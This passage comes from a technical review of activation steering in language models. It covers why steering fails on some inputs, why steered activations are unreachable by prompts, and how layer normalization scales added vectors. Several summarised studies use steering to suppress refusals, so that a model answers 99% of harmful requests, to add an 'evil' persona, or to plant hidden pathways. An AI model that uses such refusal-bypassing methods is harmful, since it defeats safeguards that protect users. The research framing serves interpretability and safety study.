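For example, let v_d = (2, 0), the sum of (1.5, 1) from the target concept and (0.5, −1) from everything else. The vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have a cosine of 0.89 with v_d, so comparing them with v_d alone would not distinguish them. According to the hypothesis, the first should work better because it leans towards the target concept's contribution.

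Gao and colleagues go further and argue that the sensitive sector of an input is unpredictable in principle. When there are more concepts than dimensions, many mixtures of concepts add up to the same v_d, so v_d does not determine which mixture is present. The same steering vector could therefore have opposite effects on two inputs with the same v_d.

The proof has a gap. It compares a mixture in which the target concept's part in the plane is larger than the combined part of the others with one in which it is smaller. But by step 3 these two parts cancel, so they always have the same size. In the example above, giving the target concept (1.5, −1) and the rest (0.5, 1) reverses the outcome, but it also changes the target concept's own direction, which the hypothesis treats as fixed. Someone who knew that direction could work out the sector from it and v_d, provided that the concept contributes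 positively. The sector is therefore unpredictable only to someone who does not know the concept's direction.

### What the tests on 100 concepts found

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, mainly in Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B Chat.

They began by mapping the cylinder around individual inputs in Gemma-2B. They optimized vectors of 20 different lengths to make the model write a chosen sentence expressing the concept, then used the main direction of these vectors as the axis and the next two to define the plane. At many points in the cylinder, they measured the loss, which is low when the model is likely to write the chosen sentence. In the cases they show, low-loss and high-loss sectors stayed in roughly the same place as the push along the axis grew, and the concept appeared earlier in the low-loss sectors.

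The same measurement in cylinders with random directions served as a control. The average loss varied by 0.51 between phases in the optimized cylinders and by 0.07 in the random ones, so the phase has an effect, but it is small compared with the variation of 6.05 along the axis. Sectors are also not very surprising, because wherever a smooth function slopes within a plane, it is lower on one side of a point than on the other.

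In another test, shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to an input's own v_d made the concept appear only at higher strengths and kept the text coherent for longer. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the perpendicular part helps activate the concept but also destabilizes the text.

The result also fits a much simpler explanation: one direction works for every input, and the individual differences contain a lot of irrelevant material. In the example with the letters, the steering vector is u and one input's own difference is u + 2w. Removing the part of u perpendicular to that difference leaves a fifth of the push along u, so the behaviour would appear later. The remaining vector is also less than half as long as u, so it would do less damage.

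The last test bears directly on context dependence. It checked whether inputs with similar difference vectors need similar steering strengths before the concept appears, as they should if an input's own difference vector determines how it responds. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence for unpredictable sectors, but it is just as consistent with difference vectors being a poor guide to the best direction. The result also makes it less likely that anti-steerable inputs can be identified by comparing their difference vectors with v.

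### The dispute about separability

According to the hypothesis, separability reflects only the push along the axis, and a vector with a strong push can still deviate in an unfavourable phase. Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that separability predicts steering success. They cite Bas and Novak, who found a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours between separation and the strength of the trait in steered text.

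This contradicts Braun less directly than it seems to. Bas and Novak measured the size of the difference between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the spread within each class. Two classes can have distant means and still overlap heavily, which would make Bas and Novak's measure high and d′ low. They also scored how much of the trait the steered text contained, not how much steering had added, so a trait the model shows without steering would count as a success. The two studies still disagree somewhat about size, since the more steerable datasets in Braun's work tended to have larger differences. It is not yet known whether d′ predicts success in free-form text.

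### Explanation or redescription?

Much of the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis is true of any set of vectors. Any vector can be split into a part along an axis and a part perpendicular to it, and when vectors add up to a vector along that axis, their perpendicular parts always cancel. The sectors could explain something, but the hypothesis defines them by whether the target concept's contribution outweighs the others, and nobody can measure those contributions. In practice, researchers find a sensitive sector by steering and observing the result. Gao and colleagues call the hypothesis a conceptual framework, not a directly verifiable property of models.

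For the theory to explain failures, we would have to be able to use it to predict which inputs will fail before anyone steers them. For small pushes, we can do this with a gradient. Let m be the score for the behaviour, for example the gap between the logits of the two answers, and let g(x) be the gradient of m with respect to the activation on input x, which is the direction in which m rises fastest. A small push αv changes m by about α v·g(x), and the input is anti-steerable when v·g(x) is negative. Computing g(x) takes one backward pass through the model. Individual outcomes can therefore be predicted for small pushes, although they are hard to predict from difference vectors.

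The overlap between concepts is the most useful part of the hypothesis because it plausibly explains side effects. So far, the hypothesis mostly redescribes steering failures on particular inputs without explaining them.

### Letting the direction vary

If failures occur because the best direction differs between inputs, choosing the direction separately for each input should fix them. A fair test would change only the direction and keep the layer, the examples and the size of the steering vector the same.

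*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a different steering direction for each input. For each selected attention head, it sorts the activations of truthful and untruthful answers into two to six clusters each, then pairs the clusters so that the directions from untruthful to truthful are as similar to one another as possible. For each new input, one variant uses the direction of the nearest cluster, and the other, called min-perp, uses the direction most closely aligned with the current activation.

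The closest baseline is inference-time intervention (ITI), which also steers selected attention heads but uses one mean direction for all inputs. The other baselines are CAA and spectral editing of activations (SEA), which replaces each activation with a combination of its projections. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, averaged over five test splits.

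| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | Min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

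The average score rose from 0.60 without steering to 0.66 with ITI and 0.75 with min-perp, so letting the direction vary more than doubled the gain. But min-perp's advantage over ITI comes mainly from three models. The advantage is small in Qwen, and min-perp did slightly worse than ITI in Mistral and Gemma 2 9B. SEA, which applies the same operation to every input, did best in Llama 2 and Qwen.

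On Llama 2, the advantage of input-dependent directions looks much larger when min-perp is compared with ITI than with CAA. The model refused to answer 37% of the questions without steering, 31% under ITI and only 8% under min-perp. CAA, which uses a single vector for all inputs, reduced refusals to 15% and scored almost as well as min-perp. Much of ITI's weaker performance on this model was therefore not due to using one direction.

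When Wang and colleagues let each input combine any untruthful cluster with any truthful one, the score fell in all six models, by an average of 0.033 compared with the nearest-cluster variant. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads also lowered the score. A likely reason is that each additional direction is estimated from fewer examples, and the resulting noise can cancel the benefit of adapting the direction to the input.

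Results on other tasks, all in Llama 3 8B, were mixed. In a game where the model divides money between itself and a stranger, steering towards four social attitudes raised the measured attitude by an average of 292% with the nearest-cluster variant, 269% with ITI and 262% with min-perp. When the task was to turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, min-perp succeeded 51% of the time, CAA 46% and ITI 37%. On prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, a single SAE latent produced 92% safe responses, compared with 85% for the nearest-cluster variant and 79% for ITI.

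These are all averages. Wang and colleagues do not report whether their method repaired the same inputs that ITI pushed the wrong way, and without that result we cannot attribute anti-steerable inputs to context dependence. The experiment shows only that a few well-estimated directions often work better than one, by an amount that depends heavily on the model.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports larger gains from a more flexible method, which trains small additions to the weights of the attention blocks on pairs of preferred and rejected responses for many concepts. The additions are the same for every input, but their effect on the activations varies with the text because attention depends on the text. On AxBench, where the overall score runs from 0 to 2, the method beat the best reference method by 0.06 to 0.65 in six models. On a personality benchmark, there was practically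 no difference.

This is not a clean test of context dependence. The reference method on AxBench was a prompt, not a fixed steering vector. Unlike ordinary steering, the new method also involves training, changes the attention weights, and acts in every layer. A fixed vector trained on the same preference pairs would have been a more informative baseline. Jafari and colleagues compared the average change their method makes for each concept with the corresponding CAA vector and found that the alignment varied from concept to concept, but some other fixed vector might have worked as well as their method.

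The best layer to steer may also vary from input to input. *Where to Steer* (2026) studies this variation and proposes predicting the best layer from the input's activations. If a vector fails on some inputs at layer 13 but would have worked on them at layer 16, a method that adapts the direction at layer 13 might fix the failure without identifying its cause.

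## Steered activations that ordinary inputs never produce

Even when a steering vector points the right way for an input, adding it can produce an activation unlike any that the model computes from ordinary text. Researchers call such activations off-distribution or off-manifold, and often blame them for steering failures, especially for incoherent text. These terms can mean three different things:

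- The activation is unreachable: no prompt produces exactly this vector.
- The activation is unusual: it lies far from natural activations by some statistical measure.
- The activation is mishandled: the later layers process it unreliably.

Only mishandling is itself a failure, and an unusual activation need not be mishandled. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both between −3 and 3 on natural inputs, and the later layers compute the score

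2h₁ − 20·max(0, h₁ − 3.1).

On natural inputs the second term is always zero, so the score is 2h₁. Setting h₂ to 50 makes the activation extremely unusual but doesn't change the score, which does not depend on h₂. Raising h₁ from 3 to 3.5 takes the activation only slightly outside the natural range, yet the score falls from 6 to −1 instead of rising to 7.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, draw this distinction for interventions in general. They call a departure from natural activations harmless if it leaves the output unchanged, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, like the second term above, that natural inputs never use.

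### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations are almost surely unreachable, meaning that with probability 1, no prompt produces them. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list all prompts, and each produces just one activation at a given layer and position. In a continuous space, these activations are scattered points with gaps between them. To be reachable, a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of these points.

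The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The MLP blocks use a smooth function such as GELU. Every activation is then a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- The model calculates with exact real numbers.

For a difference-of-means vector, the proof goes as follows. Let θ be the weights, s the steered prompt and s′ a candidate that might reproduce its activation. Define

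g(θ) = |h(s′; θ) − h(s; θ) − v(θ)|²,

where h(s; θ) includes any effect of steering at earlier tokens.

1. The candidate reproduces the steered activation exactly when g(θ) = 0.
2. The vector v is a sum and difference of activations, so g is also real-analytic in θ.
3. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero.
4. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero. Randomly drawn weights therefore give a match with probability zero.
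5. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

The result also holds for trained models, because Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved that training does not make the activations of different prompts coincide. The theorem also covers random vectors. Someone could choose a vector that moves one token's activation exactly to that of another prompt, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

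Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their main tool, SipIt, recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the activation there. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, both when steering suppressed refusal and when it added an "evil" persona.

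SipIt only finds prompts of the same length, so another experiment put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

When Mishra and colleagues accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. The model behaved normally on that prompt but very differently on the nearby steered activations. Knowing which natural activation is closest to a steered one therefore does not tell us what the model will do.

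The theorem cannot explain why steering fails, because it applies to every nonzero steering strength and equally to steering that works. Adding a vector a billionth of the usual length also makes the activation unreachable, but the output hardly changes because the later layers compute a continuous function. In the same paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 4% of 572 harmful requests without steering and 99% with it.

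The theorem also does not rule out that a prompt produces the same behaviour. Making the model begin its reply with "Here" raised the share to 0.93 without steering. Mishra and colleagues are right to warn that steering results do not show what users can achieve with prompts, but their claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour applies only to the activations, not to the text.

The theorem also does not account for the rounding that real models do, though the searches gave similar results in a model with 4-bit weights. More importantly, the theorem does not establish how close a natural activation can come to a steered one, which matters more for failure than whether the two match exactly.

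### From unusual to mishandled

The usual explanation of steering failure concerns unusual activations, and it has three premises:

1. Steering takes activations outside their natural range.
2. Training adjusted the later layers only on activations within that range.
3. Layers misbehave on activations outside the range on which they were trained.

Whether steering pushes activations outside their natural range depends on its strength. A difference-of-means vector at strength 1 moves the centre of one class to the centre of the other, where an activation need not be unusual. But Grant and colleagues found measurable departures from the natural range even for changes along a single mean direction, as well as for SAE reconstructions and swaps of learned subspaces. Stronger steering moves activations much further outside it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model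 of LLM Activations* that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer.

The premise about training is true almost by definition. But the same weights determine what a layer does inside and outside the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce, and a network can produce sensible outputs for inputs it has never received. The argument therefore depends on the claim that unfamiliar activations make layers malfunction.

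*Steerable by Design* (2026) subtracted a further vector from the activations of models already steered or trained to express a concept. At the extreme strength where that vector was twice as long as the activation, every model had lost most of the concept and nearly all of its fluency, whichever method had been used.

At ordinary steering strengths, distance from natural activations poorly predicts what happens later in the model's computation. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted units were inactive on every test prompt, but could push the answer in either direction when an intervention moved later activations outside their natural range. Among interventions that produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen tested whether distance could identify those that succeeded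 because of a planted pathway.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at distinguishing successes that depended on a planted pathway from genuine ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a random pathway case is ranked as farther away than a random genuine one, was between 0.21 and 0.46. The pathway cases tended to lie closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push was enough to trigger many of the pathways, while genuine successes often required a larger one.

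They also tested unmodified models by limiting each later neuron they examined to its natural range and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. Of the successful difference-of-means pushes, at up to five times the mean difference, at most 0.2% relied on out-of-range activity. This is evidence that such pushes can work without abnormal activity in later neurons, but the check mostly missed unusual combinations of normal values. It detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that only create such combinations, compared with 80% to 94% of those that drive single neurons out of range. It also covered only simple one-token answers and left out the pushes that failed.

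How predictably a model's output responds to steering depends on the direction of the steering vector as well as on how far it moves the activation. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured the curvature of a behavioural loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the steering vector changes. In some directions, which they call sharp, a tiny change causes large and erratic swings in behaviour. Steering along these directions moved 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the condition. Removing the sharp component from an ordinary steering vector typically shortened it by less than 3% and hardly turned it (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.974), but reduced the curvature along the vector by a median factor of four.

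### The validity-decay model

The idea that unfamiliar activations cause misbehaviour also has a mathematical form. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, assume that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. They call this reliability validity. In this report's notation, validity at steering strength α is

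D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p).

Here α₀ is the strength at which the activation lies on the surface, L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply validity drops. Positive and negative strengths each have their own α₀, L and p.

Xu and colleagues use D to predict two quantities, both based on a pair of answers to the same question, one expressing the concept (A⁺) and one expressing its opposite (A⁻):

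- Preference is log P(A⁺) − log P(A⁻).
- Utility is the log-odds of giving either answer, log[(P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)) / (1 − P(A⁺) − P(A⁻))].

Their equations are

preference = (kα + c)·D(α) + b,
utility = c′·D(α) + b′,

where k is the push towards the concept per unit of strength and the other letters are constants. Steering affects preference both by pushing the activation towards the concept and by reducing validity, but it affects utility only by reducing validity.

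The table shows an example with α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, k = 1, c′ = 5 and the other constants set to zero.

| α | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.3 |

Preference rises and then falls, while utility falls throughout. Bas and Novak observed the same pattern for trait expression and coherence. With p = 0.5, preference would level off instead of falling.

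Xu and colleagues fitted these equations to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and on ten AxBench concepts. For difference-of-means vectors, the equations explained 95% to 99% of the variation in preference and 97% to 99% of the variation in utility. The equations fit almost as well when the intervention was LoRA or direct fine-tuning of one set of weights.

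The equations describe the curves well, but this is weak evidence for the explanation. The preference equation has nine adjustable constants and the utility equation has eight, enough to fit many smooth curves that rise and then level off or fall. Xu and colleagues never measured the surface or the distance to it. They inferred validity from the same curves it is supposed to explain, so any other mechanism that weakens the effect at high strength would fit as well. The validity formula also allows validity to rise until α reaches α₀, which does not quite match their assumption that validity falls as steering gets stronger.

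The utility measure is also flawed because it falls whenever the two prepared answers become less probable, even if the model writes a different, coherent answer. A better test would measure how far the steered activations are from natural ones at each steering strength and check whether that distance predicts a separate measure of coherence.

Results from the same study suggest that adding a fixed vector need not damage the text much. Xu and colleagues trained a vector to favour the answer expressing the concept while keeping both answers probable. On AxBench, this vector scored 1.65 out of 2 in each model on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency. The difference-of-means vector scored 1.06 in Gemma and 1.00 in Qwen, and the unsteered models scored about 0.5. Both vectors produce unreachable activations, so unreachability cannot explain the difference between their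 scores.

### A natural-sized edit that works

If unusual activations cause the failures, steering with changes of natural size should be safer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) first shows a case where such a change works very well.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Every state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves, so the model cannot get it by counting them. They then flipped this bit inside the model with a kind of difference-of-means steering. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two values of the bit, kept only the part that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, and added it at layer 12 to the activation at the token for the current bit, leaving the written token unchanged.

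If the model uses the edited activation as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the edited state rather than the written one. It did so on 80% of test items in one system of moves and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after edits of the same rank in other subspaces. Mistral-7B did so on 93% and 94%.

Two controls provide evidence that the edit did not simply push the model towards a particular answer. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move and kept the edit, the predicted bit usually changed to match the new move. They also inserted an activation from another sequence in which the same state had led to a different next bit. In the first system of moves, the model's prediction matched the current move on 80% of items and the other sequence's next bit on 20%.

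Training the model to write out every state gave it a compact place to store the bit, and later computation read the bit from there. Behaviours such as flattery may have no such place, but the experiment shows that a natural-sized change at one layer can be enough to steer a model.

### Function Vectors many times larger than the natural change

The same researchers got very different results with Function Vectors, the sums of average attention-head outputs that Da Silva and colleagues had tested. For English-to-Spanish translation, they took prompts with ten correct translations and made copies with the Spanish words shuffled to follow the wrong English words. They chose the heads whose outputs did most to restore correct answers in the shuffled prompts, and added the Function Vector built from those heads at the last token.

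In the move-tracking model, a Function Vector produced the target state on 64% of held-out items in the first system of moves, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But the two methods changed the activations very differently. The Function Vector's change was 2.2 times as large as the direct edit's, its cosine with the direct edit was only 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that stores the bit.

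Shih and colleagues then studied two ordinary language tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English to Spanish in Llama. They tested whether a successful Function Vector recreates the activation that a correct prompt would have produced. If it does, two other interventions on the shuffled prompt should also work: copying in the correct prompt's activation at the same layer and token, and adding the Function Vector scaled to the size of the difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' activations.

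Neither did. The table gives the effect on the target answer in 64 new prompts per model.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function Vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function Vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Four other directions at the same full size | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

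A score of 1 is the gain from copying in the correct prompt's last-token activation at the chosen layer and every later layer. These include the final layer, from which the model computes its answer, so a score of 1 is the full difference between the correct and the shuffled prompt.

At full size, the Function Vector was 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When it was reduced to natural size, it had almost no effect. Steering can therefore depend on an unusually large change, which fits poorly with the view that steering fails because it moves activations away from natural ones.

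In Llama, the Function Vector's direction mattered too, since four other vectors of the same size had little effect or the opposite effect. In Qwen, three of the four other vectors worked slightly better than the Function Vector, and one of those three was the Function Vector for a different task. The Function Vector's success in Qwen is therefore poor evidence that it represents the past tense.

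Shih and colleagues also changed which labels stood for the answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse when the labels changed. The vector therefore worked at least partly by pushing the models towards particular words rather than towards whichever answer was correct.

These results do not show that natural-sized steering usually fails. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there. The layers were also early, block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama. At that depth, the last token may not yet carry much task information, and later attention blocks may collect it from the examples. The correct activation would then have little effect on its own, because later blocks would still attend to the shuffled examples. A natural-sized change might work better at a later layer.

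The factors of 77 and 26 also compare the vector with the difference between two prompts, not with the whole activation, so they do not measure how far the steered activation lies from natural ones in general.

Still, other evidence suggests that small pushes can be too weak to make a model express a new concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with random ones at strengths from 0.4 to 100. As long as the text stayed fluent, both kinds promoted tokens that were already responsive in that context. If the target concept was not among them, steering did not produce it without making the text less fluent. For such inputs, having no effect and breaking the text may have the same underlying cause.

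### Returning activations to the natural range

If unusual activations damage the text, moving them back towards natural ones should repair it. The simplest methods restrict the size of the change. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales each steered activation to its original length and keeps its component along the steering vector within fixed limits. The paper finds that beyond a certain strength the steering effect levels off while repetition gets much worse, which is a reason to set such limits. But an activation of ordinary length can still point in a very unusual direction.

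Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, instead restricted the direction of the steering vector. To study harmful conversations with people in crisis, they steered three models towards several harmful traits at once. They recorded activations on 500 prompts, found the directions in which these varied most, and kept only the part of each steering vector that lay within those directions. They tried subspaces of 4 to 256 dimensions as well as unrestricted vectors, and all six settings they selected used subspaces of 32 to 256 dimensions.

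This suggests that restricting the direction preserves coherence, but a simpler explanation is that removing part of the vector made it shorter. The search tested no strength below 1.0, so an unrestricted vector at a strength of, say, 0.7 might have done as well.

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of generative model best known for producing images, on a billion natural activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. After ordinary steering, their method corrects the activation in three steps:

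1. Standardize the steered activation h + αv, and mix it with an equal share of random noise.
2. Remove the noise in 20 steps with the diffusion model, which pulls the result towards activations that are common in natural text.
3. Undo the standardization and pass the result to the next layer.

The noise erases fine details, including many unnatural ones, while the larger shift towards the concept should mostly survive.

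With this correction, steered text expressed the concept more strongly at equal fluency. This held for 500 SAE latents in the 8B base model, three character traits in the 8B instruction-tuned model, and positive and negative sentiment. The gain was largest when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, which is when one would expect unnatural activations to do the most damage.

A weaker push alone cannot explain these gains. Weakening uncorrected steering also makes text more fluent, but the text then expresses less of the concept. Luo and colleagues tested uncorrected steering at a range of strengths, and corrected steering gave a better trade-off between fluency and concept than any of them. Diffusion models trained with more computing power, which fit natural activations better, also improved steering more. Together, these results are good evidence that unnatural activations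 cause part of the damage from strong steering.

However, the correction does not restore normal text. For the "evil" trait, uncorrected steering at strength 2 and corrected steering at strength 3 both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, so the correction allowed stronger steering for the same loss of fluency.

One likely reason is that the diffusion model handles each token separately, without access to the surrounding text, so it can turn a strange activation into a common one that does not fit the sentence. Even when applied to unsteered activations, the correction slightly increased the base model's prediction loss, by 0.05. *UniSteer* (2026) gives a similar generative model a written description of the desired activations, which could keep more of the intended meaning but does not by itself supply the missing context.

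An intervention can succeed without producing unusual activations. Grant and colleagues searched a 7B model for a subspace whose contents they could swap between inputs, and penalized swaps that produced unnatural activations. The penalty made the swaps more natural without making them less accurate. The curved paths of Wurgaft and colleagues also stayed close to natural activations.

It is still unclear which unnatural property causes the damage. The diffusion model corrects the activation's length, its direction and the relations between its components together. Luo and colleagues compared this correction with uncorrected steering, but not with rescaling the activation to its original length. If rescaling brought most of the same gain, the main problem would be the activation's length.

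## What layer normalization does to an added vector

Layer normalization rescales every activation before it enters a block, so the block receives only the activation's direction, not its length. A steering vector therefore affects the next block only by changing that direction. How much the direction changes depends on the activation's original length, which varies between tokens, layers and models.

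### The two formulas

Let h have d components and length |h|. RMSNorm divides h by the root mean square of its components, then multiplies each component by its own learned weight:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = g ⊙ √d · h/|h|.

Here g is the list of learned weights and ⊙ means multiplication component by component. (Real models add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Before multiplication by g, the result always has length √d, which is 64 when h has 4,096 components, and doubling h does not change the result.

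LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean μ of the components and adds learned offsets b:

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ1)/σ + b,

where 1 is the vector of all ones and σ is the standard deviation of the components. As Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out, subtracting the mean removes the component of h along the all-ones vector. A steering vector in that direction would have no effect on any block of a LayerNorm model, at any strength.

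Mean subtraction probably explains few real steering failures. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, and in six of them the average angle between an activation and the all-ones vector was within 1.5 degrees of 90. Vectors built from such activations should change little when layer normalization subtracts their mean.

The learned weights could matter more. In Llama-3-8B, normalization rotated activations by an average of about 20 degrees before the attention block and 25 degrees before the MLP block. A steering vector concentrated in components with small weights would reach the block weakened. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for maths problems, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 did worse than those for neighbouring layers,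 and Sinii and colleagues traced this to the normalization at the input of layer 25. This result comes from only one model, and the vectors were trained rather than computed as differences of means.

In most current models, normalization applies only to the copy that each block reads:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h)),
h ← h + MLP(Norm(h)).

The steering vector keeps its full length in h, but the normalized copy of h has a fixed total length, so the vector's length there depends on how large it is relative to the rest of h.

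### A push of 50 on an activation of length 100

Suppose an activation has length 100 and a steering vector v has length 1 and is perpendicular to it, ignoring the learned weights. Adding αv gives the activation a length of √(100² + α²). After normalization, its cosine with v is α/√(100² + α²), and its original components are 100/√(100² + α²) times the size they would be without steering.

| Strength α | Cosine with the concept | Share kept by the rest |
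|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The cosine cannot exceed 1, so the effect saturates. When α is small, the cosine grows almost in proportion to it. At α = 50 the cosine is 11% below the proportional value of 0.5, and at α = 100 it is 29% below the proportional value of 1. By α = 1,000, increasing α further has almost no effect.

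The last column shows the suppression of context. Steering removed nothing from the raw activation, but normalization now divides all of it by a much larger number. At α = 1,000, whatever the activation held about the topic, the grammar and the language of the text reaches the next block at a tenth of its usual size. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same effect for models that generate video, in which a single very large component shrinks the normalized share of all the others. (The reverse also happens: removing a component enlarges the share of what remains, which contributes to self-repair.)

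If someone steers every token and keeps raising α, all the blocks end up receiving nearly the same vector whatever the prompt was. So does the unembedding, since the model normalizes once more before it. The next-token predictions then approach one fixed distribution, which would produce repetitive nonsense.

A curve can also bend for reasons other than saturation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model with no normalization, where the logits are a matrix times h + αv. Even there, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows, because the few tokens that the vector favours most eventually take probability from the others. The position of the peak also varies with context. So neither a decline at high strength nor a best strength that varies between inputs is evidence, on its own, that normalization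 is the cause.

Can normalization reverse the effect of a vector? The cosine with v itself always rises with α. But a later block may read the concept along a slightly different direction w. Write ĥ for h/|h|, and let w also have length 1. A small push then changes the component of the normalized activation along w in proportion to

α(w·v − (w·ĥ)(v·ĥ))/|h|.

This is negative when the activation already points far enough along both w and v. For example, if the cosine between w and v is 0.1, it is negative when the activation has a cosine of 0.35 with each. Such an input would be anti-steerable even though v points partly along w. The frequency of such inputs is unknown.

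### Unequal doses between tokens and layers

If the same steering vector of length 50 is added to a token activation of length 20, the result has a cosine of 0.93 with the steering vector. After normalization, the rest of the activation is only 0.37 times as large as it would have been without steering. A strength that is moderate for one token can therefore be excessive for another.

Activation lengths vary widely, but most of the extreme values seem to belong to tokens that steering often doesn't modify. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured an average length of 12 and a maximum of 549. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the coefficient of variation of activation length (the standard deviation divided by the mean) three quarters of the way through seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 140%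 across all prompt tokens but only 12.5% across generated tokens. Much of the difference comes from the first token of the prompt, which has an unusually long activation in Llama and Qwen models.

Activation lengths varied by a similar amount, 11% to 16%, across generated tokens in the other instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. If the average length is 100 and the standard deviation is 12.5, adding a vector of length 50 gives cosines with that vector of roughly 0.41 to 0.50 for tokens within one standard deviation of the average. Differences in steering strength between generated tokens are therefore probably a minor problem in these models.

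Differences between layers are larger. Activations grow with depth as the blocks' outputs accumulate, and *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes the growth as exponential. Suppose that 21 later layers add about 42 perpendicular outputs of length 60, so that the rest of the activation grows in length from 100 to 400. The push keeps its full length of 50, but its cosine with the full activation drops from 0.45 to 0.12.

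Fading does not by itself explain why early pushes fail, because a concept the model writes into the stream at the same layer fades by the same factor, and training has adapted the later blocks to that. The growth of activations with depth matters more for the choice of α. At a layer where activations have length 400, a push of 50 starts at 0.12, and it takes a push of 200 to reach 0.45. A difference-of-means vector partly adjusts for this because it is usually longer where the activations are longer, but rescaling it to length 1 removes that adjustment.

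*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by making the strength relative to each token's own activation:

h′ = h + α|h|v.

A perpendicular push with α = 0.5 then gives a cosine of 0.45 with the added vector at every token, in every layer and model. This equalizes the relative strength of the push at the point where the vector is added, but it doesn't address saturation or lost context.

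### Why length still matters

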